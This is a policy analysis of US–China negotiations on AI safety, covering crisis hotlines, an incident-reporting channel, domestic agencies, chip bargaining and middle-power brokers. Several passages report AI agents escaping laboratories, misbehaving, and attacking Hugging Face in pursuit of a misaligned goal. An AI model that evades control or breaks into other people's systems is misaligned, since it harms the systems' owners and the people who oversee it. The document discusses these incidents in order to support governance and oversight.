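Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported in June 2016 that, according to American security executives and government advisers, China appeared to be keeping its word. By March 2018 the US Trade Representative had concluded that China was conducting and supporting thefts from American companies' networks. The regular dialogue had also lapsed after a single round under Trump in 2017.

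Morrison's memo also covers some less successful promises. Between 2010 and 2016 China promised at least eight times not to make foreign companies hand over technology in return for market access, but American officials still considered the problem unsolved in 2017. Chinese officials could apply this pressure without writing anything down, and companies were afraid to complain. A hacked company, by contrast, could hire investigators and find evidence. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty if the only people who knew about a violation worked for the laboratory responsible.

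### Crisis lines that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a direct line between their presidents since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but China has often declined to talk during the crises when contact mattered most.

- **May 1999.** After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, President Bill Clinton tried to call Jiang Zemin. Jiang did not take a call for a week.
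- **April 2001.** After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, Chinese officials did not answer the US ambassador's calls for hours.
- **February 2023.** After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his counterpart, Wei Fenghe. China refused, and said Washington had not created a suitable atmosphere for talks.

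China's refusal of a call in 2023 is particularly discouraging because the two militaries already had rules on crisis communications, completed in 2015 according to the White House. Even with those rules, Beijing did not think a call was in its interest. In 2026 China said the two countries had agreed to sign another memorandum on the same subject.

Beijing has several reasons to leave a call unanswered. It withdraws military contact to show displeasure, as it did after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Chinese officers may also have no authority to speak until the Communist Party's leaders have decided on a position. And some Chinese strategists want to discourage American forces from operating near China, and think crisis lines make those operations safer.

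But China does take some calls. In October 2020 General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his Chinese counterpart to assure him that the United States was not about to attack. China may have taken that call because it offered reassurance Beijing needed, whereas the 2023 call would have required a Chinese minister to discuss an aircraft his government was still defending.

An AI incident channel would probably work just as unevenly. Beijing would have strong reason to listen if Washington warned that an American agent had escaped and was attacking Chinese computers. It would have much less reason to answer an American complaint about a Chinese model, or to report its own failure while officials were still deciding whom to blame. The channel would be most useful if a duty officer could send and acknowledge written warnings without waiting for a minister, as staff at the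 Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers do.

Officials would also have less time to respond in an AI crisis. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University warns that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. A delay of several hours, as in 2001, could make the channel useless. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. The Soviet record supports this, since the hourly tests and yearly naval reviews gave officials practice when little was at stake. But practice would not have been enough in 2023, because Beijing had decided not to talk.

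### Where the arms-control analogy fails

**Private companies build AI.** The US and Soviet governments owned every missile covered by the INF Treaty and commanded every warship covered by the sea agreement. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out that the heads of AI companies decide when to release a powerful model, and that nuclear weapons have no equivalent. The US and China would therefore need domestic laws to keep promises about what these companies do. Governments have managed this before. For example, inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention have visited private chemical plants since 1997.

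The 2015 promise is a closer parallel. The 72 groups FireEye tracked included soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and perhaps criminals, and it was often impossible to tell which of them the government directed. Obama and Xi dealt with this by promising not to "knowingly support" theft. That wording lets a government keep its promise by not finding out what the groups it supports are doing. A similar clause in an AI agreement would give a government a reason to ask its companies fewer questions.

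**Limits on AI are hard to verify.** *Proving the Negative* judges the computing behind frontier AI harder to verify than missiles but easier than biological weapons. A large cluster of chips is easier to find than a fermenter, but it may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies at once. An inspector checking how it was used could learn how a leading laboratory organises its work, or how quickly a rival could mobilise its computing power. Better analysis software can help inspectors spot a banned training run, but it can also extract more secrets from the records.

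In early 1963, Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington wanted seven. Underground tests needed inspections because instruments could not always distinguish them from earthquakes. The treaty signed that year left underground tests out. Two governments negotiating over AI may similarly leave out whatever they cannot check, and the training of new models would be an obvious candidate.

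**AI changes within months.** Negotiators spent six years on the INF Treaty, and the missiles remained much the same in that time. At the rate of improvement cited in the MIRI draft treaty, the computing power needed for a given AI capability would fall about 700-fold in six years. A limit based on technical details could be useless before anyone signed it. The hotline and the sea agreement stayed useful longer because they covered behaviour. The hotline survived the change from teleprinters to computers, and aiming a missile at a passing ship is as provocative now as it was in 1972. A promise to report an escaped AI agent would still make sense several generations of models later.

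**AI has large civilian value.** Destroying 2,692 missiles did not deprive any hospital or business of a useful product, and it saved money on maintenance. Limiting frontier AI would deprive both countries of useful products and income, and the leading country would also lose some of its advantage. *Proving the Negative* argues that a country expecting a lasting and decisive advantage from AI would have little incentive to join even a system of mutual warning, because the system would make its lead less useful.

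The lessons about communication are least affected by these differences, because governments can still exchange warnings, practise using a hotline and review accidents every year even if they cannot measure each other's models. The lesson that only leaders can settle some disputes also still applies. If a testing agreement stalled because Beijing wanted looser chip controls in return, for example, only the two presidents could resolve it, just as only Gorbachev could separate a deal on missiles from the dispute over missile defence.

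The INF Treaty's method of counting and destroying equipment does not transfer well to AI, because a data centre is legal and useful unless someone runs a prohibited program on it. The long negotiation that preceded the treaty does not transfer well either. The Soviet biological weapons programme is still a fair warning about AI, because the Soviet Union exploited features of biological work that AI shares, including civilian cover and activity that is hard to identify from outside.

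### Sharing safety methods with a rival

Knight and Singer (2026) make a more modest use of Cold War history in *America and China Can Make AI Safer*, a Foreign Affairs essay. They point out that American scientists told the Soviet Union about technologies to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Each country was safer if the other's weapons could not go off without an order. They also note that Boeing and Airbus follow common safety standards while competing for customers.

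Under one proposal, Washington and Beijing would discuss how to look for dangers in AI without sharing what they find. They could compare how they organise red teams, groups that try to break a model's safeguards, without revealing which tricks work. They could also agree on how to run laboratory studies of whether AI helps people make dangerous substances, using harmless substitutes. They could discuss filters and other safeguards outside the model, but not anything that required access to its inner workings.

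This approach avoids several weaknesses of the arms-control analogy. It does not require counting anything, companies can keep their secrets, and methods can change as fast as the models do. Knight and Singer say their proposal does not mean slowing innovation. But because it excludes a model's inner workings, it would also rule out some of the research most relevant to loss of control.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that many technologies that make AI safer have other uses, so sharing them could strengthen a rival. It also notes that the United States found it easier to share nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union, with which it had a history of engagement, than with China or Pakistan, even though circumstances otherwise favoured sharing. Washington and Beijing have had years of unofficial talks on AI, but their governments have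 very little experience of working on it together.

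## What would turn a leaders' understanding into a working agreement?

Before the incident channel could work, officials would have to define an incident, choose an office in each capital to answer warnings, and get private companies to report their accidents. Trump and Xi could order most of this without new laws. An agreement on testing or pacing would also need legislation, at least in the United States, and probably a bargain that included chips or trade.

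### What the incident channel still lacks

Suppose an AI agent escapes from an American laboratory and breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers. Chinese engineers see an intrusion from American addresses, and Beijing has to guess whether Washington ordered it. A warning could settle that question, but only if the laboratory notices the escape and tells the US government, an American official decides to warn China, and a Chinese official passes the message to someone who can act on it.

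In mid-November the governments had still not published any rules for such warnings, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Experts have suggested different triggers. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo says one likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The proposal from the New York talks might cover rogue AI anywhere in the world and any autonomous action that the other side could mistake for an attack, according to Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*.

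Chan's is probably the only one of these triggers that would have excluded July's attack on Hugging Face, since no hospital or power station stopped working. But METR has documented 44 cases of agents misbehaving, and a lower threshold may produce so many notices about minor escapes that officials stop reading them. The governments could send an immediate warning whenever an agent enters the other country's systems and a regular written summary of everything else. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders when an incident affects nuclear command or similarly critical systems.

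*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) explains why such incidents are so dangerous. Some military networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, so an agent could enter one without anybody intending a nuclear threat. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review suggests that Washington might respond with nuclear weapons to some non-nuclear strategic attacks, which may include cyberattacks.

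Officials would also have to agree what a warning may disclose. The hospital would need to know which of its systems the agent had entered, which addresses it was using and whether it was still running, but not how the model worked. The software flaw that let the agent in would be the hardest detail to agree on. The US National Security Agency (NSA) might want to keep an unknown flaw secret for its own use, but the hospital could not fix it without being told. Triolo thinks how long the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

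Sisson distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, but a government could also use the channel to pass off an attack as an accident. A warning would be more believable if it arrived before the victim noticed the break-in, because a deliberate attacker would have little reason to draw attention to it. Sharing the agent's activity logs would also help.

Finally, the other side might not answer. Beijing has sometimes failed to answer on older crisis lines. The two governments could require an acknowledgement within an hour. If none came, the sender would try the embassy and then the leader's office. This would not force anyone to reply, but an official with a written warning on file would find it harder to later treat the incident as a surprise attack.

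### Who would answer the call

Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap". Power over frontier models lies mostly with people who lack specialist knowledge rather than with those who know how to test the models. The table lists the main offices.

| Task | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the talks | Bessent, the treasury secretary | He Lifeng, a vice premier |
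| Testing frontier models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Several institutes in a network called CnAISDA |
| Clearing models for public use | No agency, though the Commerce Department can restrict foreign access | Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) |
| Handling cyber emergencies | Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with the NSA | The response centre CNCERT/CC and the public security ministry |

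CAISI has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the US government, but it can only make recommendations, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new head after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told it to temporarily stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has clashed with Bessent over chips. Bessent would therefore depend on a rival's department for both his technical experts and any offer of chip licences.

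The Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has more specialised experience, having tested Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a top-secret setting since April 2024. Asia Society thinks chemical, biological and nuclear misuse could be the easiest subject for an early technical exchange, since neither government wants these capabilities to reach third parties. Cyber operations are more sensitive because each country suspects the other of hacking it.

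He Lifeng has a similar problem in Beijing. He oversees trade talks with the United States and has allies in the economic planning commission, but another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, runs science and technology policy. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad but lacks the rank and technical staff to direct the relevant domestic agencies. The CAC has more authority, because developers must file generative AI services with it and pass security assessments. It also answers to a Communist Party commission on which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a senior role. An alert would probably reach Xi faster through the CAC than through the foreign ministry.

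Pairing the two countries' technical bodies is harder. CnAISDA, which Chinese institutions unveiled in February 2025, does not test models itself, although several of its members do. One member, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on a US trade blacklist, which would make its participation awkward. Asia Society suggests watching whether Beijing's delegation includes Zeng Yi, a respected safety scientist who heads a Beijing research institute.

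Whoever answers would need technical staff on call. The United States could run its end from the State Department's Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which already handles such messages with Russia. Al-Sayed sees an advantage in the center's short, fixed message formats. To write a similar form for AI, officials would have to decide in advance what to report and who should approve it.

United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported in November that the two governments had scheduled an AI session for the 27th and were preparing for it through their trade consultations. It named no source for the date, and neither government appears to have published an account of a meeting. By contrast, when a working group on farm trade met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, China's commerce ministry announced the meeting a day later, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio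 agrícola*.

### How each government could bind its laboratories

Governments use the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center to report what their own forces are doing, but an AI channel would depend on reports from private companies. Al-Sayed argues that an AI version would be pointless unless states regulate those companies. She also fears that talks between governments could distract from the developers responsible for failures. Triolo likewise thinks each country needs a domestic reporting system before the two can agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

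The United States does not yet require developers to let the government test frontier AI models before release. Trump's executive order of June 2026 encourages them to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, so that security agencies can test its hacking ability against a classified standard. The order mainly concerns new models nearing release, so it would be of limited use if an agent escaped during training.

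Trump could require more of AI developers without waiting for Congress. In October 2023 Biden issued an order under the Defense Production Act, a law on industrial mobilisation, that made developers report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, but he could use the same law to demand reports of escaped agents. He could also make reporting a condition of government contracts. Export law gave his administration the power to cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5, but it is poorly suited to making companies report their own accidents.

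A reporting rule would also have to address companies' fears. A company that expected its report to reach Beijing might delay it, worried about lawsuits, lost customers and trade secrets. The government could promise to keep the company's name and technical secrets out of any message abroad. It should not promise immunity, since that would weaken the company's incentive to prevent the next escape.

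China has more ways to compel its companies. The CAC could make incident reporting a condition of approving a service, and rules in force since November 2025 give network operators only hours to report serious cybersecurity incidents. But these measures might not cover an agent that misbehaves inside a laboratory, because it isn't a public service and its developer may not consider the event a cybersecurity incident.

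### What a US president can promise without Congress

Trump could set up the incident channel, send CAISI's experts to meet their Chinese counterparts and order the armed forces to keep people in charge of particular decisions. Congress has also left him wide discretion over export licences, so he could loosen or tighten many chip controls himself.

Trump has less freedom over military limits. A 1961 law requires a treaty or an act of Congress before a president can bind the United States to reduce or limit its armaments in a militarily significant way. A binding ban on some military uses of AI might well raise the question of whether this law covers software, and lawyers could argue over the answer. A pacing agreement would raise a different legal question, because Trump has no clear general power to stop a company from training a model.

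Congress can obstruct an agreement even when it does not have to approve it. Since 2011 it has used annual spending laws to restrict joint work with China by NASA and the White House science office. It could do the same to CAISI. Trump could veto a spending bill that did this, but the veto can shut down parts of the government. The State Department must also report international agreements to Congress, including some important non-binding ones, so Trump could not easily keep the terms of a deal secret.

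The Democrats will control both chambers from January. "The room for Trump to deliver whatever he promised has declined after the midterms", Guo Shan told CNA. That probably applies more to trade and chips than to AI safety, where some Democrats want far stricter limits than Trump does. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. She is only one member, but a law requiring laboratories to report accidents would be much easier to support than a pause.

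Congress would be less likely to accept looser chip controls in return for Chinese promises. The MATCH Act, a bill introduced in April, would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment to China and leave the president less room to bargain. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that such restrictions were probably "a pretty big red line for China".

Any agreement Trump makes would also have to outlast his presidency. His successor takes office in January 2029 and could immediately revoke an executive order. The AI dialogue that Biden's officials opened in Geneva did not continue after the last change of president. Asia Society thinks this was mainly because diplomats and White House staff ran it, without institutions that had technical capacity and authority. It expects new arrangements to take at least one to two years to develop, which could leave little time before the November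 2028 election.

A reporting law would last longer than an order. A channel with permanent staff and a daily routine might too. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, created in 1987, has outlasted presidents of both parties. China's leadership is likely to change less. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* says most observers expect Xi to win a fourth term at a party congress in 2027. Beijing therefore has a reason to ask for benefits it can collect before 2029, in case the next US president cancels the deal.

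### Trading one subject for another

Two governments can sometimes agree on a package even when each would reject part of it on its own. Suppose, for illustration, that a testing agreement is worth 3 to the United States and −2 to China, while looser chip controls are worth −2 to the United States and 4 to China. China would reject the first and the United States would reject the second, but together they are worth 1 to the United States and 2 to China. A real package would also have to hold up even though China could keep the chips if it stopped honouring the testing agreement.

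The two governments already negotiate in packages. China presented the incident channel as part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariff cuts and a trade council, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. A dispute over one point could stop work on the others.

Chips are the most valuable thing Washington could offer. The rule it issued on 16 November requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented overseas data centres by the end of 2027, and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times.

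Licences for the H200, an older Nvidia chip, are worth less as a bargaining offer. The H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, but Reuters reported Bessent as saying that they have ordered few. Trump has suggested allowing sales of Nvidia's better Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. That would be too late to help persuade China to accept a testing agreement now. Renewable licences for overseas computing would be a better offer, because Washington could decline to renew them if China broke its promises.

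China's strongest asset is its control of rare earths and other minerals that industry and armed forces need. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China responded the next month with sweeping controls on rare earths. Both sides then suspended their measures under the trade truce. On 24 November 2026 China extended the suspension of its curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, although it had said the new chip rule violated the presidents' understandings.

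The truce was due to expire on 10 November, but the presidents extended it to 10 January 2027, days after the new Congress convenes. If the truce ends and rare-earth controls return, officials will have little time for AI. If Trump and Xi renew the truce in Miami, they could also set dates there for the AI dialogue and name the offices that will run the incident channel.

Taiwan would be a poor subject for a trade. Xi warned Trump in May that mishandling it could push their countries into conflict, CNBC's *China Economy* (2026) reported. Neither government could make a major concession on Taiwan in return for model testing without a fierce argument at home. But a dispute over Taiwan could still end the AI talks. In July 2024, China suspended nuclear arms control talks with Washington over American arms sales to the island. The governments should therefore agree to keep the incident channel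 operating when other talks stop.

### Pressure or restraint

Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, has made the fullest case for pressure in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit. He wants the talks to cover only safety, not export controls, while Washington closes every loophole in those controls.

He argues that China will not accept limits while it thinks it can catch up. He estimated that it was eight months behind and believed that stricter controls could extend the gap to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then fear American models enough to welcome even modest limits on them, and would keep its own promises for fear of being caught and punished. The alternatives he sees are to help China catch up and trust it, or to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to change Beijing's mind.

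His strongest point is that China needs a reason to keep a deal as well as to sign it. Bessent agrees that the US lead matters, and said in May that the Chinese were willing to have good discussions about AI "because we are in the lead". The threat of sanctions also seems to have helped persuade China to negotiate over commercial hacking in 2015.

The main difficulty is that a larger lead would give the United States less reason to accept limits itself. Trump already cites the lead as a reason not to slow down. If the lead reached two years, he or his successor might see no need for a deal by the time Beijing wanted one.

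McGuire's strategy would also take time. Even if Chinese progress stopped, an eight-month gap would take 10 more months to grow to 18 months and 16 more to grow to 24. If China kept advancing at half the American speed, those periods would double to 20 and 32 months. At that pace, the 24-month gap would arrive after Trump had left office, counting from the November chip rule. By McGuire's own estimate, AI models double in capability every four months, so they would be far more dangerous by then.

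The opposite strategy is to hold back new restrictions while talks continue. Trump has partly followed it, putting off tougher chip limits before the Shenzhen summit because, he said, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there". China has also shown restraint by extending the minerals pause, and soon afterwards a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft. Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that Beijing was "having some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted.

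The best argument for restraint is the rare-earth dispute of 2025, when China retaliated within weeks of a single new American rule and both sides had to back down before they could work on anything else. An incident channel needs steady contact between officials, and frequent trade fights make that less likely. The main problem with restraint is that Beijing could threaten to leave the AI talks whenever Washington tightened a control, and so gain time and computing power in return for attending meetings. So far restraint has produced aircraft orders and farm talks, but no announced date for joint testing of AI models.

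Washington has mixed the two approaches. In November it tightened the chip rules three days before the presidents met, and Xi still welcomed Trump and promised more cooperation on AI. Moderate pressure therefore does not automatically end the talks. But Washington had also held back harsher measures, and Beijing was waiting to see how strictly it would enforce the new rules, so the episode is weak evidence of what maximum pressure would do.

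The incident channel needs neither strategy, because both countries would benefit from it however large the lead is. Testing would probably need some inducement, since an exchange could reveal valuable information. Pacing would require the leaders to settle the dispute over chips, because China has no reason to accept limits on its pace while the United States is trying to slow it further.

### September's forecasts and what followed

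Analysts did not expect much from the Washington summit. Ten days before it, the Atlantic Council published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title also advises against counting them out. In the TIME article *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw a possible opening for narrower cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

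In the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, Dylan Welch said expectations should be low because the two countries had different priorities, politics and business models. He still wanted the leaders to start building channels they would need later. After the summit, McGuire said its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, VOA reported.

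All of them were right about a slowdown. McGuire was a little too pessimistic if Bessent's account of the military understanding in Shenzhen is accurate, because that understanding went beyond what the presidents had agreed in September. Welch's advice has fared worst in practice. Within days of his article, the presidents agreed to build a channel, but ten weeks later neither government had publicly named an office to answer it.

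## Can third countries broker between Washington and Beijing?

Third countries are unlikely to become go-betweens on AI, because Trump and Xi already talk directly and neither has publicly asked for help. They could still draft definitions, compare safety tests and eventually check compliance, since no one is known to be doing this work for both governments. Singapore is probably the best place to start, because American and Chinese researchers have already worked on a common text there. It would be much less useful for third countries to threaten to withhold minerals or chip-making machines.

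### Five jobs and how they turned out

A broker can carry messages, host talks, draft text, offer to verify an agreement, or organise other states to press for one.

Pakistan carried messages between the United States and China when the two had no diplomatic relations. In 1969 Richard Nixon asked Pakistan's president, Yahya Khan, to tell Beijing that he wanted better relations, and Pakistan's ambassador later hand-delivered the Chinese replies to the White House. In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, pretended to be ill during a visit to Pakistan and flew secretly to Beijing. Nixon followed in February 1972. But after Kissinger's trip, the two governments began using their own diplomats in Paris. The channel also created a moral problem, because Nixon was reluctant to press Yahya while Pakistan's army was killing civilians on a huge scale in what is now Bangladesh.

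Singapore hosted Trump and Kim Jong Un of North Korea on 12 June 2018. It had diplomatic relations with both countries and spent about S$16 million on the meeting. The leaders signed a short statement in which North Korea promised to work towards denuclearisation, with no timetable or inspections. Their next summit, in Hanoi, ended without an agreement eight months later. Singapore could offer security and privacy, but it couldn't make up for the detailed negotiation the two sides had skipped.

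Ireland's drafting had a more lasting effect. In 1958 its foreign minister, Frank Aiken, asked the UN General Assembly to address the spread of nuclear weapons. He withdrew that draft after many governments abstained on part of it, and later submitted new versions. The Soviet bloc abstained in 1959 and the United States in 1960, but in 1961 the Assembly adopted his text unanimously. It called on nuclear powers not to give up control of their weapons to others, and on other countries not to make or acquire any. The wording let the United States keep its own weapons on allies' soil, which made the resolution easier to accept. Those terms became the core of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but Washington and Moscow wrote the treaty drafts themselves and did not finish until 1968.

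The best-known offer to verify came from the leaders of Argentina, Greece, India, Mexico, Sweden and Tanzania. In 1984 they called for a halt to nuclear testing, and they later offered to monitor one with their own experts and instruments. Mikhail Gorbachev, who had already stopped Soviet tests, welcomed the idea. Ronald Reagan wanted to keep testing and turned it down. In the summer of 1986 a private American group set up seismic instruments near the main Soviet test site and showed that monitoring there was feasible, but the United States went on testing until 1992.

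In October 1996 Canada invited governments to return to Ottawa the next year and sign a ban on anti-personnel landmines, and 122 of them did. The United States, China and Russia stayed out, but the treaty's members still destroyed tens of millions of mines. A frontier AI treaty without the United States and China would miss most of the activity it was meant to limit, because the two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the top 500 AI supercomputers, according to estimates in dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*.

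### When rivals accept a broker

Most research on mediation concerns wars and armed crises, so it applies only loosely to AI. The political scientist I. William Zartman argued that rivals become willing to settle when they are stuck in a deadlock that hurts them both and both can see a way out. Washington and Beijing are not in that position, because each still expects to gain by building better models and the accidents of 2026 have so far done them little harm.

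Zartman and Saadia Touval also found that rivals will accept a mediator that isn't neutral if they expect it to be useful, often because it is close to the other side and can influence it. Pakistan, an American ally and a friend of China, fits this description well.

Andrew Kydd's 2003 paper *Which Side Are You On?* explains why neutrality can be a handicap. A mediator that cares only about peace has a reason to tell each side that the other will not back down, even if that is false, so neither side has much reason to believe the mediator. Each side has more reason to believe such a warning from a friend. By the same logic, Washington would more readily believe that a Chinese intrusion was an accident if it heard this from an ally than from a neutral country anxious to prevent a war. Beijing would want to hear the same about an American intrusion from a country it trusted. Two brokers, one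 close to each government, might therefore do better than a single neutral one.

### What middle powers are doing about AI

The largest effort so far is a public appeal. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched it at the United Nations on 21 September 2026. President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 original signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya and Singapore. They make three requests:

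- Companies should accept mandatory testing before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating an international institution" to set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports. But the appeal is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). It also does not directly propose a slowdown, The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reports. The United States, China, Britain and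 France were not on the original list of supporters.

Trump responded the next day by telling the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, objected that negotiating a worldwide agreement would take years, during which companies could carry on undisturbed (cash.ch, *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Ireland's ten years of work on nuclear weapons suggest he is right about how long an agreement would take.

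A meeting called by President Emmanuel Macron of France on 9 November drew fewer governments but more AI developers. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, but no Chinese developer did. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public store of results that are safe to publish. Developers also agreed to provide ways to shut down their systems, and governments agreed to open confidential channels for whistleblowers, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties.

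ABC Color also reports that US Treasury Secretary Bessent took part in the Paris meeting the day before he spoke of exchanging testing practices with China. There is no evidence that the meeting gave him the idea, and the United States did not sign. Still, the meeting put middle powers in contact with the official whose work they most wanted to influence.

#### Carney's coalitions

Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, has made the fullest case for middle powers working together. On a visit to Australia in March 2026, he argued that great powers can compel others but lose money and reputation when they do. He said smaller countries that trust each other can form "different coalitions for different issues" or "let the hegemons dictate outcomes" (The Straits Times, *No surprises, no public lectures*).

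Carney also described how he deals with both presidents. At his first official meeting with Carney, Xi spent more than ten minutes on how he wanted the relationship to work. Carney summarised the message as no surprises, clarity about what matters, and no lectures in public. He said Trump deserves "respect not obsequiousness" and is more interested in other people's views in private. If Carney is right, an open appeal signed by 22 leaders is a poor way to persuade either man, and a short draft handed over privately would have a better chance.

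In September Carney called for a global "technology stability board", according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* reports that Carney's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release to see whether they do what they are supposed to. Solomon had discussed it with his counterparts in the G7, a group of rich democracies that doesn't include China.

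The model is the Financial Stability Board, which the G20 countries set up in 2009 after the financial crisis and which Carney once chaired. It is a clever choice because the United States and China both belong and its recommendations are not legally binding, so Trump's complaint about globalist control applies to it much less than to a nuclear-style agency. The board also already follows AI. Its current chair, Andrew Bailey, told G20 finance ministers that AI's effect on cyber risk was the most immediate concern for the financial system, according to Seers (2026), in *AI cyber risk now top concern for global financial system, warns FSB*.

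The comparison fails because national regulators can make banks follow the financial board's recommendations, whereas no American agency has similar power over AI developers. The financial board also grew out of a crisis that had hurt every member. On 3 December Solomon called an AI board urgent but would not say whether it would exist (Karadeglija, 2026, *Solomon says need for global AI safety board is urgent*). Canada would struggle to win Washington's support for the idea anyway. It pulled out of trade talks with the United States in August, after which Trump tried to rename Lake Ontario "Lake America".

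#### Singapore and the testing network

Singapore has done something closer to Ireland's drafting. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers, including people from leading American laboratories and Chinese universities. They produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for assessing AI risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling them after deployment. It also identifies work that competitors could share because all would benefit. The document does not bind any government, but it shows that researchers from both countries can agree on a technical text in Singapore while their governments argue over chips.

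Lawrence Wong, Singapore's prime minister, signed the September appeal because AI risks "cross borders", and said countries must keep looking for practical ways to build common ground. His government has its own interest in calmer relations. CNA's *US-China AI race* (2026) reports that both powers are courting Southeast Asia as they build AI partnerships. Singapore belongs to Pax Silica, a US-led group on AI supply chains, and Washington's November rule requires licences to ship advanced chips there. Beijing might distrust Singapore because of its membership, although the research on mediation suggests that a link to Washington need not disqualify it.

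The existing network of government testing bodies is less suitable for reaching China, which was not among its founding members. Since 2024 the network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has linked institutes from countries including Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and the United States. The Paris signatories want it to help make test results comparable across countries. Its members have run joint exercises in which several institutes test the same model to see whether they get similar answers. A US–China testing agreement would need this kind of practice, and inviting a Chinese institute to one exercise would be easier than negotiating full membership.

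#### The United Nations

The UN can at least include both countries. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel studies only non-military AI and does not prescribe policy.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief, on the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, on the same day as the Finnish–Norwegian appeal. In the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), co-chair Yoshua Bengio says three conditions came together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. The panel warns that a local failure could spread across borders, though it does not predict a severe loss of control. The risk of such spread is the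 reason for an incident channel.

An account like this could be useful in a dispute over whether an incident was an accident, because neither government wrote it. But the panel published more than two months after the attack, and officials in a crisis would need an answer within hours. The Dialogue is slower still, and because every UN member is invited, it is better suited to presenting a US–China text than to writing one.

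### Does anyone need a broker?

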